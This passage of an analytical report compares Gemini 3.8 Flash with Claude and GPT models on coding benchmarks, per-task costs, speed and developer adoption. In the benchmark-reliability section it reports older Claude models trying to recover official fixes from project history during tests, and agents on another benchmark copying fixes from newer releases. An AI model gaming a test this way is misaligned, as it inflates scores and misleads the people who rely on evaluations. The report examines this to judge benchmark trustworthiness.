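This result is the strongest evidence that Gemini 3.8 Flash had not caught up. Google published the score on the same card as the model's near-tie on DeepSWE, and it had no reason to exaggerate a result this bad. The two versions also show that an easy test can hide differences between models. When every model passes about nine tasks in ten, too few tasks remain to distinguish a good model from a much better one.

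SWE-bench Pro uses real changes from actively maintained projects. Gemini scored 61.6%, three points behind Sol and almost 18 behind Opus. That was only slightly above 3.7 Flash's 60.4%, even though Gemini's DeepSWE score rose by more than eight points between the two models. One explanation is that Google's September training improved the model's performance on long tasks more than on shorter ones. SWE-bench Pro also has faults, discussed below, that make the gap with Opus hard to interpret.

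Fable 5.1, the best Claude model, scored higher than Opus 5 and Sol on other tests in Anthropic's document. FrontierSWE v2 tests agents on 34 very large tasks, such as translating a scientific program from one language to another, and the strongest models often work for close to 20 hours on each. Fable scored 0.57 out of 1, Opus 0.52 and Sol 0.32. On CursorBench, which the code-editor company Cursor builds from real requests, Fable scored 73.4%, Opus 70.0% and Sol 67.2%. Both sets of scores predate Gemini 3.8 Flash, but they make it unlikely that a model that matched Opus on DeepSWE would also match Fable on the longest tasks.

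### The Artificial Analysis index

On release day, Artificial Analysis' *Google has released Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026) gave the model 59 on its Intelligence Index at high effort, three points more than 3.7 Flash. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 61 in September and Fable 5.1 scored 66. Sol also scored 59 at one step below its maximum effort.

The effort setting affected the score more than the upgrade from Gemini 3.7 Flash did. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 57 at medium effort, the default, and 52 at low. A developer who switched from 3.7 Flash at high effort to 3.8 Flash at its default would have gained one point.

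The index combines several tests and covers much more than coding. 3.8 Flash improved most, by 12 points, on a test that simulates customer service at a bank. It also improved on GDPval-AA, a set of professional tasks from many occupations. The coding test that contributed to the rise was Terminal-Bench 2.1, on which the leading models already had similar scores, so the index may understate how far Gemini trailed at difficult programming.

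Artificial Analysis also measured speed. At high effort, Gemini wrote about 300 tokens a second and took an average of 2.5 minutes per task. It produced so much text that Fable 5.1, a larger model, finished sooner at medium effort, taking 2.1 minutes.

### Six trees in New York

Programmers also compared the models by giving them the same request, and APPSO collected several of these comparisons the day after the release. In the most striking one, a blogger called AI Pulse Daily asked for a densely detailed 3D scene of New York that would run in a web browser. Opus 5's scene had 1,840 trees, while Gemini 3.8 Flash's had six and Gemini 3.7 Flash's had ten.

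The number of trees is a poor measure of quality, because a scene with 200 well-placed trees might look better than one with 1,840. More seriously, Gemini left out three features that the request specified: stripes on the pedestrian crossings, rippling light under the water and a colored-fringe effect like that of a cheap lens. It added five camera positions, a title card and a live clock, but much of what it added was not in the request.

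Testing a model on one prompt can reveal a mistake but not how often the model makes it. After a single failed attempt, the usual 95% confidence interval for the true failure rate runs from 2.5% to 100%. Bloggers also tend to publish results that surprised them. If a model skips requirements in one job out of ten and 50 people try one prompt each, about five will see it happen, and they will have more reason to post than the other 45.

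Other models skip requirements too. Datacurve found that earlier Claude models left out part of a multi-part request in about two-thirds of the attempts it examined, while GPT models did so least often. It would take many more prompts to tell whether Gemini's omissions in New York mean that 3.8 Flash is unusually prone to this.

Gemini was very quick in most of the other comparisons in APPSO's article. The developer Tim Jayas gave both models the same prompt and waited 37 seconds for Gemini and 24 minutes for Opus. The company AI/ML API had them build four small physics scenes, including a bursting balloon and a mushroom cloud. Gemini took less than 70 seconds for each, and Opus's slowest took nearly five minutes.

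A developer named Aditya had Gemini and Kimi K3, a Chinese open model, build the same game about a sticky ball. Gemini finished far sooner, but its game had clearly worse ball movement and overall design. Gemini was nevertheless five points ahead of Kimi on Datacurve's leaderboard that month. DeepSWE's tests can check whether a function returns the right value, but not whether a game is fun to play, which is what Aditya was judging.

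### Why the tests disagree

Some of the disagreement comes from how the models are tested. In DeepSWE v1.1, Datacurve kept the same tasks as in the first version but changed how it ran and graded them, and repaired or removed some unreliable tests. Gemini 3.5 Flash's score rose from 28% to 37%, while most other models' scores changed by less than four points. That increase, with no change to the model, was as large as the later gain from Gemini 3.7 Flash to 3.8 Flash.

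Google's own documents give different scores for Terminal-Bench 2.1. The launch card lists 3.8 Flash at 89.4% and 3.7 Flash at 85.8%, an improvement of 3.6 points. Google Cloud's guide lists them at 90.8% and 81.6%, an improvement of 9.2 points.

A shared harness makes model comparisons fairer but less realistic. Few people do their daily work in mini-SWE-agent, and most who pay for Opus probably run it in Claude Code or a code editor. Datacurve checked whether models do equally well in their makers' own harnesses, but only on ten tasks, too few to rule out a sizeable difference.

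Small details of the instructions also matter. Shi says that SWE-bench Pro's standard prompt includes a sentence telling agents that someone else has taken care of the tests, which made even strong models less likely to check their own work. This might hurt Gemini 3.8 Flash especially, because much of its improvement seems to come from repeated checking. That could be one reason its SWE-bench Pro score hardly rose, though I know of no experiment that tests this.

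The benefit of extra effort depends on what the graders penalize. FrontierCode, a set of 150 tasks from the AI company Cognition, fails any change that touches files outside the request. Fable 5.1 got its best score at medium effort. At higher settings it solved more of the problems but lost points for small extra edits, such as adding a comment to a neighboring file.

Public tasks create a different problem, because a model may have seen the answers. SWE-bench Pro and the older SWE-bench Verified draw on public code changes, so the solutions, tests and programmers' discussions may all be in a model's training data. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* drops the older benchmark because of two major problems, including faulty tests, and Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* labels it "Flawed". Seven models score between 95% and 97% on Vals AI's archived *SWE-bench Verified leaderboard*.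 Scores that high are hard to reach by skill alone if some of the tests fail correct solutions.

SWE-bench Pro may have a similar problem. Datacurve's audit found that the benchmark's tests failed some good solutions (25% false negatives) and passed some bad ones (8% false positives). If the first figure means that a quarter of all correct solutions fail, even a perfect programmer would score only 75%, yet Opus and Fable scored 79% and 81%. Either the audit exaggerated the fault, or the Claude models are good at producing the particular solution that the tests expect. The audit should be treated with some caution, because Datacurve was promoting a rival benchmark and measured how often the tests disagreed with an AI judge, which can also be wrong.

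An agent can also look for the answer during a test. In Datacurve's trials and the SWE-bench Pro attempts it examined, Claude Opus 4.6 tried to recover the official fix from a project's history 25% of the time, and Opus 4.7 did so 18% of the time. Gemini models did it about 1% of the time, and GPT models never did. These were older Claude models, many of their attempts to find the fix may have failed, and Anthropic may have blocked this in its own tests. But Claude leads GPT and Gemini by about 15 points on SWE-bench Pro and by almost nothing on DeepSWE, where the history isn't available, so I trust the DeepSWE comparison more.

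Datacurve has published DeepSWE's tasks along with their solutions, so later models could learn from them, which would make their scores less reliable. Snorkel AI's *Agentic Coding Leaderboards* reports a related problem on another benchmark, where agents copied fixes from newer releases of the software they were supposed to repair. Snorkel dropped five tasks from its scores as a result.

Automatic tests also miss poor design, such as bloated or duplicated code. Snorkel AI's *Senior SWE-bench* tries to measure this with an AI judge that compares each solution with an expert's and assesses its size, approach and craftsmanship. A solution that passes the tests earns a "basic" pass, and one that also meets every quality standard earns a "tasteful" pass. Claude Fable 5, the early leader, earned a tasteful pass only 29.1% of the time.

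The results for Gemini's immediate predecessor were not encouraging. The leaderboard from Snorkel AI shows these scores for three models in the same harness:

| Model | Basic passes | Tasteful passes | Share of basic passes that were tasteful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 44.2% | 14.7% | 33% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.1% | 16.8% | 41% |
| GLM-5.2 | 35.8% | 17.9% | 50% |

Gemini 3.7 Flash passed the tests more often than the other two, but it wrote the fewest solutions that a demanding colleague would accept. An ordinary benchmark, which only counts passed tests, would have ranked the three in the opposite order. Google built 3.8 Flash on this model in three weeks and promoted its ability to keep working on long tasks, so it may well have the same weakness. If it does, a team that replaced Opus with Gemini because the two tied on DeepSWE would get code that works about as often but takes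 longer to review and clean up.

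## What does a finished coding task cost with each model?

In September 2026, Gemini 3.8 Flash cost about $3.19 in model use for each DeepSWE task it solved, compared with about $16 for Claude Opus 5. Gemini's figure will double in January, when Google's introductory price ends, but will still be 40% of Opus's. Google's cost advantage over OpenAI is smaller and may not last.

### Prices per token

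Until the end of 2026, Google charges $0.75 for a million tokens of input to Gemini 3.8 Flash and $3.75 for a million tokens of output. On 1 January 2027 those prices double to $1.50 and $7.50. Google Cloud lists the same increase for 3.7 Flash, so developers can't avoid it by going back to the older model.

OpenAI cut its prices for GPT-5.6 Sol on 21 August from $5 and $30 to $4 and $20, and promised the lower prices until at least 21 November, according to *Sol now costs over 20% less*, a post on OpenAI's community forum. The other prices below come from OpenAI's price list, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* and the newsletter article *Claude Debuts Another Opus*.

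| Price per million tokens | Input | Cached input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, to 31 December 2026 | $0.75 | $0.075 | $3.75 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, from 1 January 2027 | $1.50 | $0.15 | $7.50 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $4.00 | $0.40 | $20.00 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $5.00 | $0.50 | $25.00 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | $10.00 | – | $50.00 |
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | $10.00 | $1.00 | $50.00 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (November) | $8.00 | $0.20 | $40.00 |

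The amount of text in a token varies between companies. *Cost Per Task, Not Cost Per Token* (Solovey, 2026) reports that Claude's recent Opus models split English text into about 1.88 tokens per word, compared with 1.17 for GPT-5. At equal token prices, Opus would therefore cost about 60% more than GPT-5 to read the same page.

### From tokens to a bill

Because agents resend their history, the number of turns and the price of cached input matter as much as the headline price. The example agent in the first section processed 190,000 tokens over ten calls. With perfect caching, 28,000 of those tokens are new and 162,000 are cached. If the model also writes 1,000 tokens per call, the bill at Gemini's introductory price is:

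(28,000 × $0.75 + 162,000 × $0.075 + 10,000 × $3.75) / 1,000,000 ≈ $0.07

Without caching, the bill would be $0.18. Ten more calls would raise it to $0.15 with caching and $0.51 without. Caching therefore keeps the cost roughly proportional to the number of turns, instead of letting it grow much faster.

*Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (Smékal, 2026) found the same link between turns and cost in 2,700 runs of the Chinese model Kimi K3 on five bug-fixing tasks. Output made up 2.7% of the tokens but 51% of the bill, because the agent read 96% of its input from the cache. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found that input drove the cost of eight older models, even with caching. Both results can be right, since the split depends on each company's prices and on how much of the history is cached.

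Most output is also thinking that the user never reads. *The Reasoning Tax* (2026) found that thinking accounted for a median of 94.7% of spending on generated tokens, and that its share rose with reasoning effort. In Smékal's runs, moving from low to maximum effort raised the typical cost from $0.12 to $0.56.

Gemini 3.5 Flash, an earlier Google model, had lower token prices than GPT-5.5 but cost more per solved task on the DeepSWE benchmark. *Gemini API pricing* (aicodelimits, 2026) lists it in May at $1.50 per million input tokens and $9 per million output tokens, less than a third of GPT-5.5's $5 and $30. But a copy of the June DeepSWE leaderboard, posted in *DeepSWE Benchmark updated with GLM 5.2 and updated results for other models* (theanonymousone, 2026), shows average costs of $7.34 per attempt for Gemini and $7.23 for GPT-5.5. Gemini produced six times as many output tokens and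 passed 37% of attempts, compared with 67% for GPT-5.5. Each solved task therefore cost about $20 with Gemini and $11 with GPT-5.5.

By September, Gemini 3.8 Flash had a low cost per task as well as a low price per token. Opus 5 costs 6.7 times as much as Gemini for every kind of token in the table, but only five times as much per DeepSWE attempt ($11.84 versus $2.36, by Shao's figures). Gemini evidently used about a third more tokens, weighted by price, which offset only part of its price advantage.

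The cost gap with OpenAI was narrower on the Artificial Analysis index. Gemini cost $0.58 per task at high effort, compared with $0.95 for GPT-5.6 Sol and $3.69 for Claude Fable 5.1. Doubling Gemini's price would raise its cost to $1.16 per task, more than Sol's, and Sol also scored higher. OpenAI's mid-sized GPT-5.6 Terra cost $0.53, already less than Gemini at high effort, but scored two points lower.

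Artificial Analysis also found that 3.8 Flash cost about 40% more per task than 3.7 Flash, which cost $0.40, even though their token prices were identical. It attributed the increase to 30% more output tokens and more turns on agent tasks. The turns probably mattered more, because the extra output comes to about 11,000 tokens per task, or $0.04 at Gemini's price, less than a quarter of the $0.18 increase.

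### Cost per solved task

Failed attempts also cost money, so dividing the cost per attempt by the pass rate gives a fairer measure. Together AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 vs GPT-5.6 Sol on DeepSWE* (2026) gives a cost of $8.37 per attempt for Sol at the prices before the August cut. At the new prices, the same tokens would cost about $6.46.

| DeepSWE v1.1 | Cost per attempt | Pass rate | Cost per solved task |
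|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, introductory price | $2.36 | 74% | $3.19 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, January price | $4.72 | 74% | $6.38 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, after the price cut | about $6.46 | 73% | about $8.90 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11.84 | 74% | $16.00 |

The Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro costs less per solved task than Gemini. Together AI, which sells access to open models, reports that DeepSeek passed 62.8% of attempts at $0.24 each, or about $0.38 per solved task.

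These figures are averages over a whole benchmark. They don't predict the cost of retrying a particular task until it succeeds, because a model that fails a task once is likely to fail it again. Sol failed all four attempts on 16 of the 113 tasks, whereas the expected number would be less than one if each attempt had an independent 72.7% chance of success.

Tasks that models fail can also cost more than tasks they solve. Bai and colleagues found that the eight models they tested generally used more tokens on tasks that all eight failed than on tasks that all eight solved. They suggest that models keep rereading files and retrying because they have no reliable way to detect that they are stuck.

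### When is the more expensive model worth it?

The model bill leaves out the programmer who has to deal with a failure. Suppose a more expensive model costs *d* more per attempt and its probability of success is higher by *q*. If each failure costs *H* in human time, the better model saves an average of *q* × *H* per task, so it is worth buying when:

H > d / q

Opus costs $9.48 more than Gemini per DeepSWE attempt. If it succeeded five percentage points more often (an invented figure), it would be worth the higher price only when a failure costs more than $9.48 / 0.05, or about $190. That is almost two hours of work for an engineer whose time costs $100 an hour. At Gemini's January price, the threshold falls to about $142. The measured difference on DeepSWE was only 0.3 points, which may well be chance. If it were real, the threshold would be above $3,000.

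Opus is much easier to justify on very hard work. On Terminal-Bench 4.0 it led Gemini by almost 33 points. If it cost $9.48 more per task there as well, it would pay for itself whenever a failure cost more than about $29. Harder tasks probably widen the difference in cost, but even if the difference were five times as large, Opus would pay for itself whenever a failure took an engineer more than about an hour and a half. Finishing a failed physics simulation by hand could easily take a day.

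On the easier tasks of SWE-bench Verified, Vals AI measured a 97% pass rate for Opus 5 at $1.29 per task and 93% for OpenAI's small GPT-5.6 Luna at $0.04. Opus costs $1.25 more per task and fails four percentage points less often, so it saves money only if fixing a failure costs more than about $31 ($1.25 / 0.04). That threshold is lower than in the $190 example because Opus costs so little extra on short tasks. But an engineer can often correct a small failed fix in ten minutes, which costs about $17, so Luna would be the better choice. The four-point difference is uncertain because some of the benchmark's tests are faulty.

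JetBrains' *Get Gemini 3.8 Flash With 75% Off* likewise suggests Gemini 3.7 Flash instead of 3.8 for minor fixes.

A team can try one model first and give only the tasks it fails to another. Together AI calculated that running DeepSeek first and giving its failures to Sol would solve 83% of DeepSWE tasks at $3.35 each. By the same calculation, using Gemini first and Opus second would cost $2.36 + 0.26 × $11.84, or about $5.44 per task, less than half the cost of using Opus alone. The real cost might be higher, because the tasks that Gemini fails are probably harder than average for Opus too. The method also depends on knowing when the first model has failed. Together AI used the benchmark's hidden tests to check this, but a programmer has only the tests their team has written.

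Unnoticed failures are a stronger reason to pay for reliability. Solovey accounts for them separately by multiplying the chance that a wrong result gets past the checks by the cost of cleaning it up. He recommends the more reliable model once clean-up costs more than about five to ten times a single attempt. That rule would favor Opus far too much here, since $190 is 80 times the cost of a Gemini attempt. He was comparing Claude with OpenAI models that were much closer in price.

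Review time could matter more than any of this, because engineers spend it on successes as well as failures. At $100 an hour, six minutes of an engineer's time costs $10, which is more than the $9.48 Gemini saves over Opus. If Gemini's code took six minutes longer to review and tidy on every task, the saving would be gone, even if both models had the same pass rate. This is a real possibility for 3.8 because Gemini 3.7 Flash did poorly on code quality, but nobody has published the review times needed to check.

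### Speed

Gemini 3.8 Flash averaged 48,000 output tokens per task on the Artificial Analysis index. At about 300 tokens a second, writing them takes more than two and a half minutes, which is roughly all of its measured time per task. Because it used more tokens than 3.7 Flash, it took longer to finish, at 2.5 minutes per task compared with 2.2.

Lower effort saves both time and money:

| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Index score | Cost per task |
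|---|---|---|
| High | 59 | $0.58 |
| Medium | 57 | $0.41 |
| Low | 52 | $0.24 |

At low effort, a task took 0.8 minutes. High effort costs about 40% more than medium and scores two points higher, so Google's default of medium seems sensible for routine work.

The rivals also differ greatly in time per task. On SWE-bench Verified, Opus averaged 9 minutes 37 seconds and Sol 3 minutes 2 seconds. If an engineer paid $100 an hour only waited, the extra six and a half minutes would cost about $11, many times what the model itself costs. The real cost is lower because engineers usually do other work while they wait.

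Companies also charge extra for faster service. Anthropic's fast mode for Opus 5 runs about 2.5 times as fast for twice the price. Google charges 80% extra for priority service on 3.8 Flash and halves the price for work that can wait, such as a large batch of edits run overnight.

### Subscriptions

Many developers pay for a subscription rather than by the token. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* lists Claude Pro at $20 a month and Max at $100 to $200, both with access to Opus 5. OpenAI includes GPT-6 Astra in several ChatGPT plans with weekly or monthly message caps, according to Yotta Labs (2026), although OpenAI bills some plans by the token.

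A subscriber who is below the cap pays nothing extra for another task, so Gemini's lower price gives them little reason to switch. At the per-token price, a DeepSWE attempt with Opus costs $11.84, so a $200 Max subscription costs the same as about 17 attempts. Anyone who gets more work than that out of the plan pays less per task than the benchmark figure.

Google's low prices matter more to companies that run agents through the API, because they pay for every attempt. Individuals can also use 3.8 Flash through the API's free tier, within limits. Google may then use their prompts and code to improve its products, which few employers would accept for private code.

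## How much do developers use Google's coding tools, inside and outside the company?

Google's Antigravity had 5 million weekly users in early December 2026, about twice as many as in July. In a survey of more than 15,000 professional developers that ended in July, 6% used Antigravity at work, compared with 39% who used Claude Code.

### Which tools do developers use at work?

JetBrains, which sells code editors, ran that survey worldwide from May to July 2026 and published the results in *AI Coding Agents* (JetBrains Research, 2026). In January, it had asked more than 10,000 developers similar questions for *Which AI Coding Tools Do Developers Actually Use at Work?* (JetBrains Research, 2026).

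| Tool | Used at work, January | Used at work, May–July | Had heard of it, May–July |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 18% | 39% | – |
| GitHub Copilot | 29% | 21% | 79% |
| Codex | 3% | 16% | 65% |
| Cursor | 18% | 12% | 75% |
| OpenCode | – | 7% | 42% |
| Antigravity | 6% | 6% | 47% |

The share of developers who had heard of Antigravity rose from 29% to 47% by the summer, but the share who used it didn't grow, except in India, where use at work rose from 10% to 15%. Among developers who knew of Antigravity, the share using it at work fell from about one in five in January to about one in eight by the summer. For Codex, that share rose from one in nine to one in four. A lack of publicity therefore doesn't explain Antigravity's small share.

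JetBrains set quotas by region and weighted the answers to match the world's developers. Its January advertisements didn't mention AI, to avoid attracting mostly enthusiasts or skeptics. The company sells its own coding agents, but that gives it no obvious reason to favor Anthropic over Google. The two surveys differ somewhat in design, which could explain a change of a point or two, but not Claude Code's rise of 21 points.

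Other surveys have quite different results because they reached different people. The Pragmatic Engineer, a newsletter about software engineering, surveyed more than 900 of its subscribers early in 2026, and they probably try new tools sooner than most developers. Claude Code was their most-used tool, and 75% of those at the smallest companies used it, according to The Pixel Pioneers' *AI Tooling for Software Engineers in 2026* (2026), a repost of the results. At companies with over 10,000 employees, 56% used Copilot, according to COR Summit's *Claude Code overtakes Copilot*.

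Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, polled about 1,100 people in late April. For work with a single agent, 65% used Copilot and 50% used Claude Code. Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026) also found that 40% of developers used agents daily, while JetBrains reported 68% only a few weeks later. That gap is a good reason not to combine the two surveys' results in one ranking.

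Stack Overflow's larger annual survey isn't a reliable guide to the trend either. In 2026, it changed both its question about AI and how it identifies professional developers, as Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* explains.

All of these tool shares date from before Gemini 3.8 Flash, and there is no later wave of data to compare them with, so they can't show whether the model led more developers to use Google's tools.

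### What the companies count

Google and OpenAI publish their own user numbers, which are more recent but less informative.

| Product | Weekly users | Date in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Antigravity | 1.5 million | Early February |
| Antigravity | 2.4 million | 22 July |
| Antigravity | 5 million | 5 December |
| Codex | 5 million | 3 June |
| Codex and ChatGPT Work | 8 million | Mid-July |
| Codex, probably with ChatGPT Work | 20 million | Late August |

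The first Antigravity figure comes from Alphabet's *2025 Q4 Earnings Call* and the second from *Q2 2026 earnings call* (Pichai, 2026). *Google's Antigravity Hits 5 Million Weekly Users* (Faisal, 2026) reports the third, which project lead Varun Mohan announced on X. By these figures, monthly growth rose from roughly 9% before late July to 18% afterwards.

This is the only before-and-after comparison for one of Google's coding tools, and it is encouraging for the company. But Google released several other models in those months besides 3.8 Flash, and also made the tool available to more people. 凤凰网's *谷歌Antigravity周活跃用户突破500万，官方将为所有用户重置Gemini额度* (2026) reports that users in Hong Kong and Macau can now use it without changing their account's region, and that free accounts can use one of the Gemini 4 models. It isn't possible to tell how many of the extra 2.6 million users came for a better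 model.

Between February and July, Antigravity's weekly users rose by 60%, while its share in JetBrains' surveys did not change. These figures are compatible because JetBrains asked professionals what they used at work, whereas Google counts anyone who opens the tool in a given week, including students and people working on personal projects. Much of the growth may have come from those two groups.

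OpenAI's count covers an even wider group. Codex had about 600,000 weekly users at the start of the year, and by June about 20% of its users weren't developers, according to 虎嗅网's *被骂了一年的Codex，怎么突然爆了？* (2026). In July, according to 董's *单周暴涨2.5倍、5个月涨了7倍！OpenAI的Codex用户已突破800万*, OpenAI merged the Codex app into the ChatGPT desktop app, introduced ChatGPT Work for office tasks, and began reporting Codex and ChatGPT Work users together. The head of Codex attributed the 20 million in August to Codex alone. But internal OpenAI data that CNBC obtained showed about the same number for all the company's coding and work agents, so the figure probably includes people who have never written code.

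The June and July counts are the fairest to compare. Codex then had about twice as many weekly users as Antigravity, which is close to JetBrains' ratio of 16% to 6%. The gap had probably widened by late August. OpenAI's 20 million is four times Google's December figure, but it is unknown how many of the additional users are programmers.

The available figures for Claude Code are for revenue. Its annualized revenue (the current rate of sales extended over a full year) was about $2.5 billion in February and over $14 billion in June, according to 虎嗅网's *Codex开始“反杀”Claude Code了吗？* (2026), which doesn't give a source for either number. Growth then slowed sharply. A longer copy of the article, DoNews' *Codex开始“反杀”Claude Code了吗？* (2026), cites estimates from the tracking firm TickerTrends of $14.3 billion on 6 July and $15.1 billion on 10 August, and suggests that Anthropic had already reached the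 developers who were easiest to win.

Even the $15 billion figure excludes much of what Anthropic earns from programming. The company's total annualized revenue was about $65 billion at the end of July, and part of the rest comes from companies that pay to use Claude in their own coding tools.

Neither Pichai's July remarks nor Alphabet's June investor presentation (Alphabet, 2026) gives revenue for Antigravity. The latest figures for Codex and Claude Code are from August. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said the company's enterprise business doubled in the third quarter (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Promotes Codex as It Seeks More Enterprise Customers*, 2026), but that business includes everything OpenAI sells to businesses.

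### Why 22 billion tokens a minute isn't a measure of coding

Google's model APIs were processing nearly 32 billion tokens a minute by late October, up from 22 billion in July and more than four times the level of a year earlier, according to *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (Rijo, 2026). That is strong evidence of demand for Google's models, but it shows very little about coding.

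Google doesn't break down its API token total by purpose, so coding could be a tenth of the total or more than half. Other uses can consume a lot of tokens. If a phone company had Gemini summarize a million customer calls a day, at 5,000 tokens each, it would use 5 billion tokens a day. That equals 25,000 runs of the ten-call agent in the first section, at about 200,000 tokens a run.

The total may also leave out some coding. Alphabet described an earlier figure as "direct API use by our customers", and a developer who uses Antigravity through a subscription isn't obviously using the API directly. In June, Google's models were processing 3.2 quadrillion tokens a month across all its products, while the API rate was 19 billion a minute:

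19 billion × 60 × 24 × 30 ≈ 0.82 quadrillion tokens a month

So the API accounted for only about a quarter of Google's tokens.

Token counts also measure the amount of text processed rather than the work completed. Gemini 3.8 Flash writes more than 3.7 Flash to do the same job, so customers who switched would have raised the count even if they gave the model no more work. Shao noted that Google was short of computing capacity, so the count also partly reflects how much Google could supply.

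Google's count of 9 million developers who build with its models each month also doesn't measure how many use its coding tools. It would include a programmer who adds a Gemini chatbot to a shopping app but writes the app's code with Claude Code.

### How much of Google's new code does AI write?

At Google, AI generated about 50% of new code in autumn 2025 and 75% by April 2026. Li still cited the April figure in July, and neither the June investor presentation nor Pichai's July remarks included a newer one.

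Google's full description is "AI-generated and approved by engineers", which excludes suggestions that engineers rejected. Approved code may still have been easy to write, or been replaced within a month. The description also doesn't specify whether Google counts lines, characters or whole changes, or how it classifies code when an engineer rewrites half of what the model produced.

These details could change the result a lot. If AI and people each did half of the jobs, but AI wrote three lines where a person would write one, AI would produce 75% of the lines.

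The increase from 50% to 75% doesn't show that engineers write less code by hand. Suppose a team used to write 50 lines by hand and accept 50 from AI. If it still writes 50 by hand but now accepts 150 from AI, AI's share rises to 75%. The extra 100 lines may be useful, or they may be tests that nobody needed. The Pragmatic Engineer reports that engineers distrust this kind of measure and that every workplace struggles to prove its AI tools work.

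Anthropic's percentages are higher than Google's, but they cover different code. The company's figure of more than 80% covers all its code. *My LLM coding workflow going into 2026* (Osmani, 2026) gives about 90% for Claude Code alone, a recent product that its developers use to write its own code. Google's 75% covers new code across a company with decades of older software, much of which an agent has to understand before it can change anything. An equally good agent could therefore write a smaller share of the code at Google. Comparing a percentage from OpenAI with either company's would also require knowing what code it covers.

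Google's internal token count depends less on definitions. In June, Alphabet told investors that its developer tooling was processing more than three trillion tokens a day, and that the number was doubling every few weeks. In April, Google had counted 40,000 engineers who used agents every week. Divided among them, three trillion tokens a day is 75 million each, or about 375 runs of the ten-call agent. Few people can supervise that many runs, so either the number of users had grown a lot since April, or agents that run for hours in the background were using most of the tokens. Either would mean that Google had come to use agents very heavily by the summer, though its ranking of teams may have inflated the total.

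### What employees told 404 Media

The employees who spoke to 404 Media in May complained about the quality of AI-generated code and the work that followed, but they didn't dispute that AI was producing a lot of it.

Some of the complaints were jokes on Memegen, an internal message board. Besides the screenshot of Jetski's simulated figures, employees shared a meme about AI inventing "fake proto fields", nonexistent entries in a Google data format. Another meme, with more than 160 upvotes, showed the author of a huge AI-written change dancing while the reviewers stared into the distance. One employee estimated that colleagues had posted between several hundred and a few thousand anti-AI memes in a year, with more whenever Jetski broke down. Because people use the board to complain, the memes are evidence of faults but not of how common those faults are.

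One employee said that AI had made writing code less of a bottleneck, but that everything else had become a bottleneck. The employee listed Google-wide testing, build times (the time it takes to turn source code into a working program), delays in human review, and slow infrastructure. Many colleagues had concluded that Google built its systems to be stable and intentionally slow.

A small increase in output can cause a large delay if reviewers are already busy. Suppose a group's engineers write 80 changes a day and its reviewers can handle 100, so nothing waits for long. If agents raise the output to 120, the backlog grows by 20 changes a day. After ten working days, 200 changes are waiting, and a new one takes two days to reach a reviewer. The engineers are writing 50% more changes, but the group finishes only 25% more. Reviewers could clear the queue by reading less carefully, but then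 more faults would reach customers.

The same employee described pressure to "inflate counter factual metrics", that is, to exaggerate how long a project would have taken without AI. An agent could easily generate 100 tasks, the employee said, but finishing the job still needed a person and took as long as ever. One of Google's best examples depends on this kind of estimate. Pichai told investors in July that a Chrome team was on track to do two years of work in three months by having models restructure old code. Restructuring suits agents, because the program should behave exactly as before and tests can check that it does. But the employee's account is a reason to be careful with the two-year figure, which, unlike the three months, can't be measured.

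A second employee said that managers had cancelled a testing project and moved its staff to work on agents. If testing was already a bottleneck, that was probably a bad decision. The employee said they felt burnt out by the constant changes and were applying for other jobs.

Google replied that it encourages engineers to "vigorously test and critique" its internal tools, that keeping people involved is critical, and that it refines the tools based on feedback. It didn't deny any of the bottlenecks in its reply. Accounts from two employees and a message board can't show how typical these experiences were, but a better model wouldn't by itself fix slow reviews and builds, and one that writes code faster could make them worse.

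### Why developers stay with a tool, and why they leave

Programmers form strong habits around a coding agent, as the DoNews article points out. They learn which requests it handles well and which mistakes to look for. Much of that knowledge is specific to one model in one harness, so a developer who switches will be slower for a while as they learn the new tool.

A team also customizes its agent. At the online shop, the programmers might have written instructions describing how the code is organized, connected the agent to their bug tracker, and given it permission to run tests but not to access customer records. Some of this setup would carry over to a new tool, but someone would have to check all of it.

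Contracts matter most at large companies. COR Summit attributes Copilot's strength there to slow procurement, existing agreements with GitHub, and IT departments that prefer Microsoft's products. A large company also has to trust the supplier with its code, and its security staff may take months to approve a new supplier. The Pragmatic Engineer reports that Wealthsimple, a Canadian finance company, took two months to choose a tool for code review alone. WeTravel had five engineers score about 100 comments from AI reviewers and decided that none of the products suited its code.

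Suppose a company's 200 engineers each lose ten hours switching from Claude Code with Opus 5 to a tool that uses Gemini 3.8 Flash. At $100 an hour, the switch costs $200,000. If each task then saves $9.48, the difference in cost per task on DeepSWE, the company breaks even after about 21,100 tasks. At five tasks per engineer per week, that takes 21 weeks, or 28 at Gemini's January price. By then Anthropic or OpenAI will very likely have released something better or cheaper, so it can be sensible to wait even when a rival's model is good.

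Individual developers change tools much faster than this. About 3% used Claude Code at work in the spring of 2025, and 39% did a year later. Cursor lost a third of its share in about five months. JetBrains concludes that having a better product now matters more than being tied to one company's tools. JetBrains has an interest in that conclusion because it sells editors that work with everyone's agents, but its figures support it.

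Those editors make it easier to switch coding agents. In a JetBrains editor, a developer can choose Claude, Codex, Copilot or OpenCode in the same chat window, and can add dozens of other agents, including Cursor, through a shared standard, the Agent Client Protocol. The developer doesn't have to move the project and can return to the old agent the same day.

Many developers keep their old tool when they start using a new one. The shares in JetBrains' summer survey, including 9% for its own tools, add up to 110%, so some developers must use at least two. Usage limits encourage this, because someone who runs out of quota in one tool can continue in another. The companies know this, and Anthropic raised Claude Code's weekly limits by 50% within hours of OpenAI's announcement that it had passed 7 million users. Google reset its quotas in December for the 19th time since May.

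Claude Code was the most-used tool for 31% of all developers, or about four in five of those who used it at work. In January, its users had given it a 91% satisfaction score, the highest of any tool in the survey. For Google's tools to become these developers' main tools rather than their second ones, Google would have to persuade people who are mostly happy with Claude Code.

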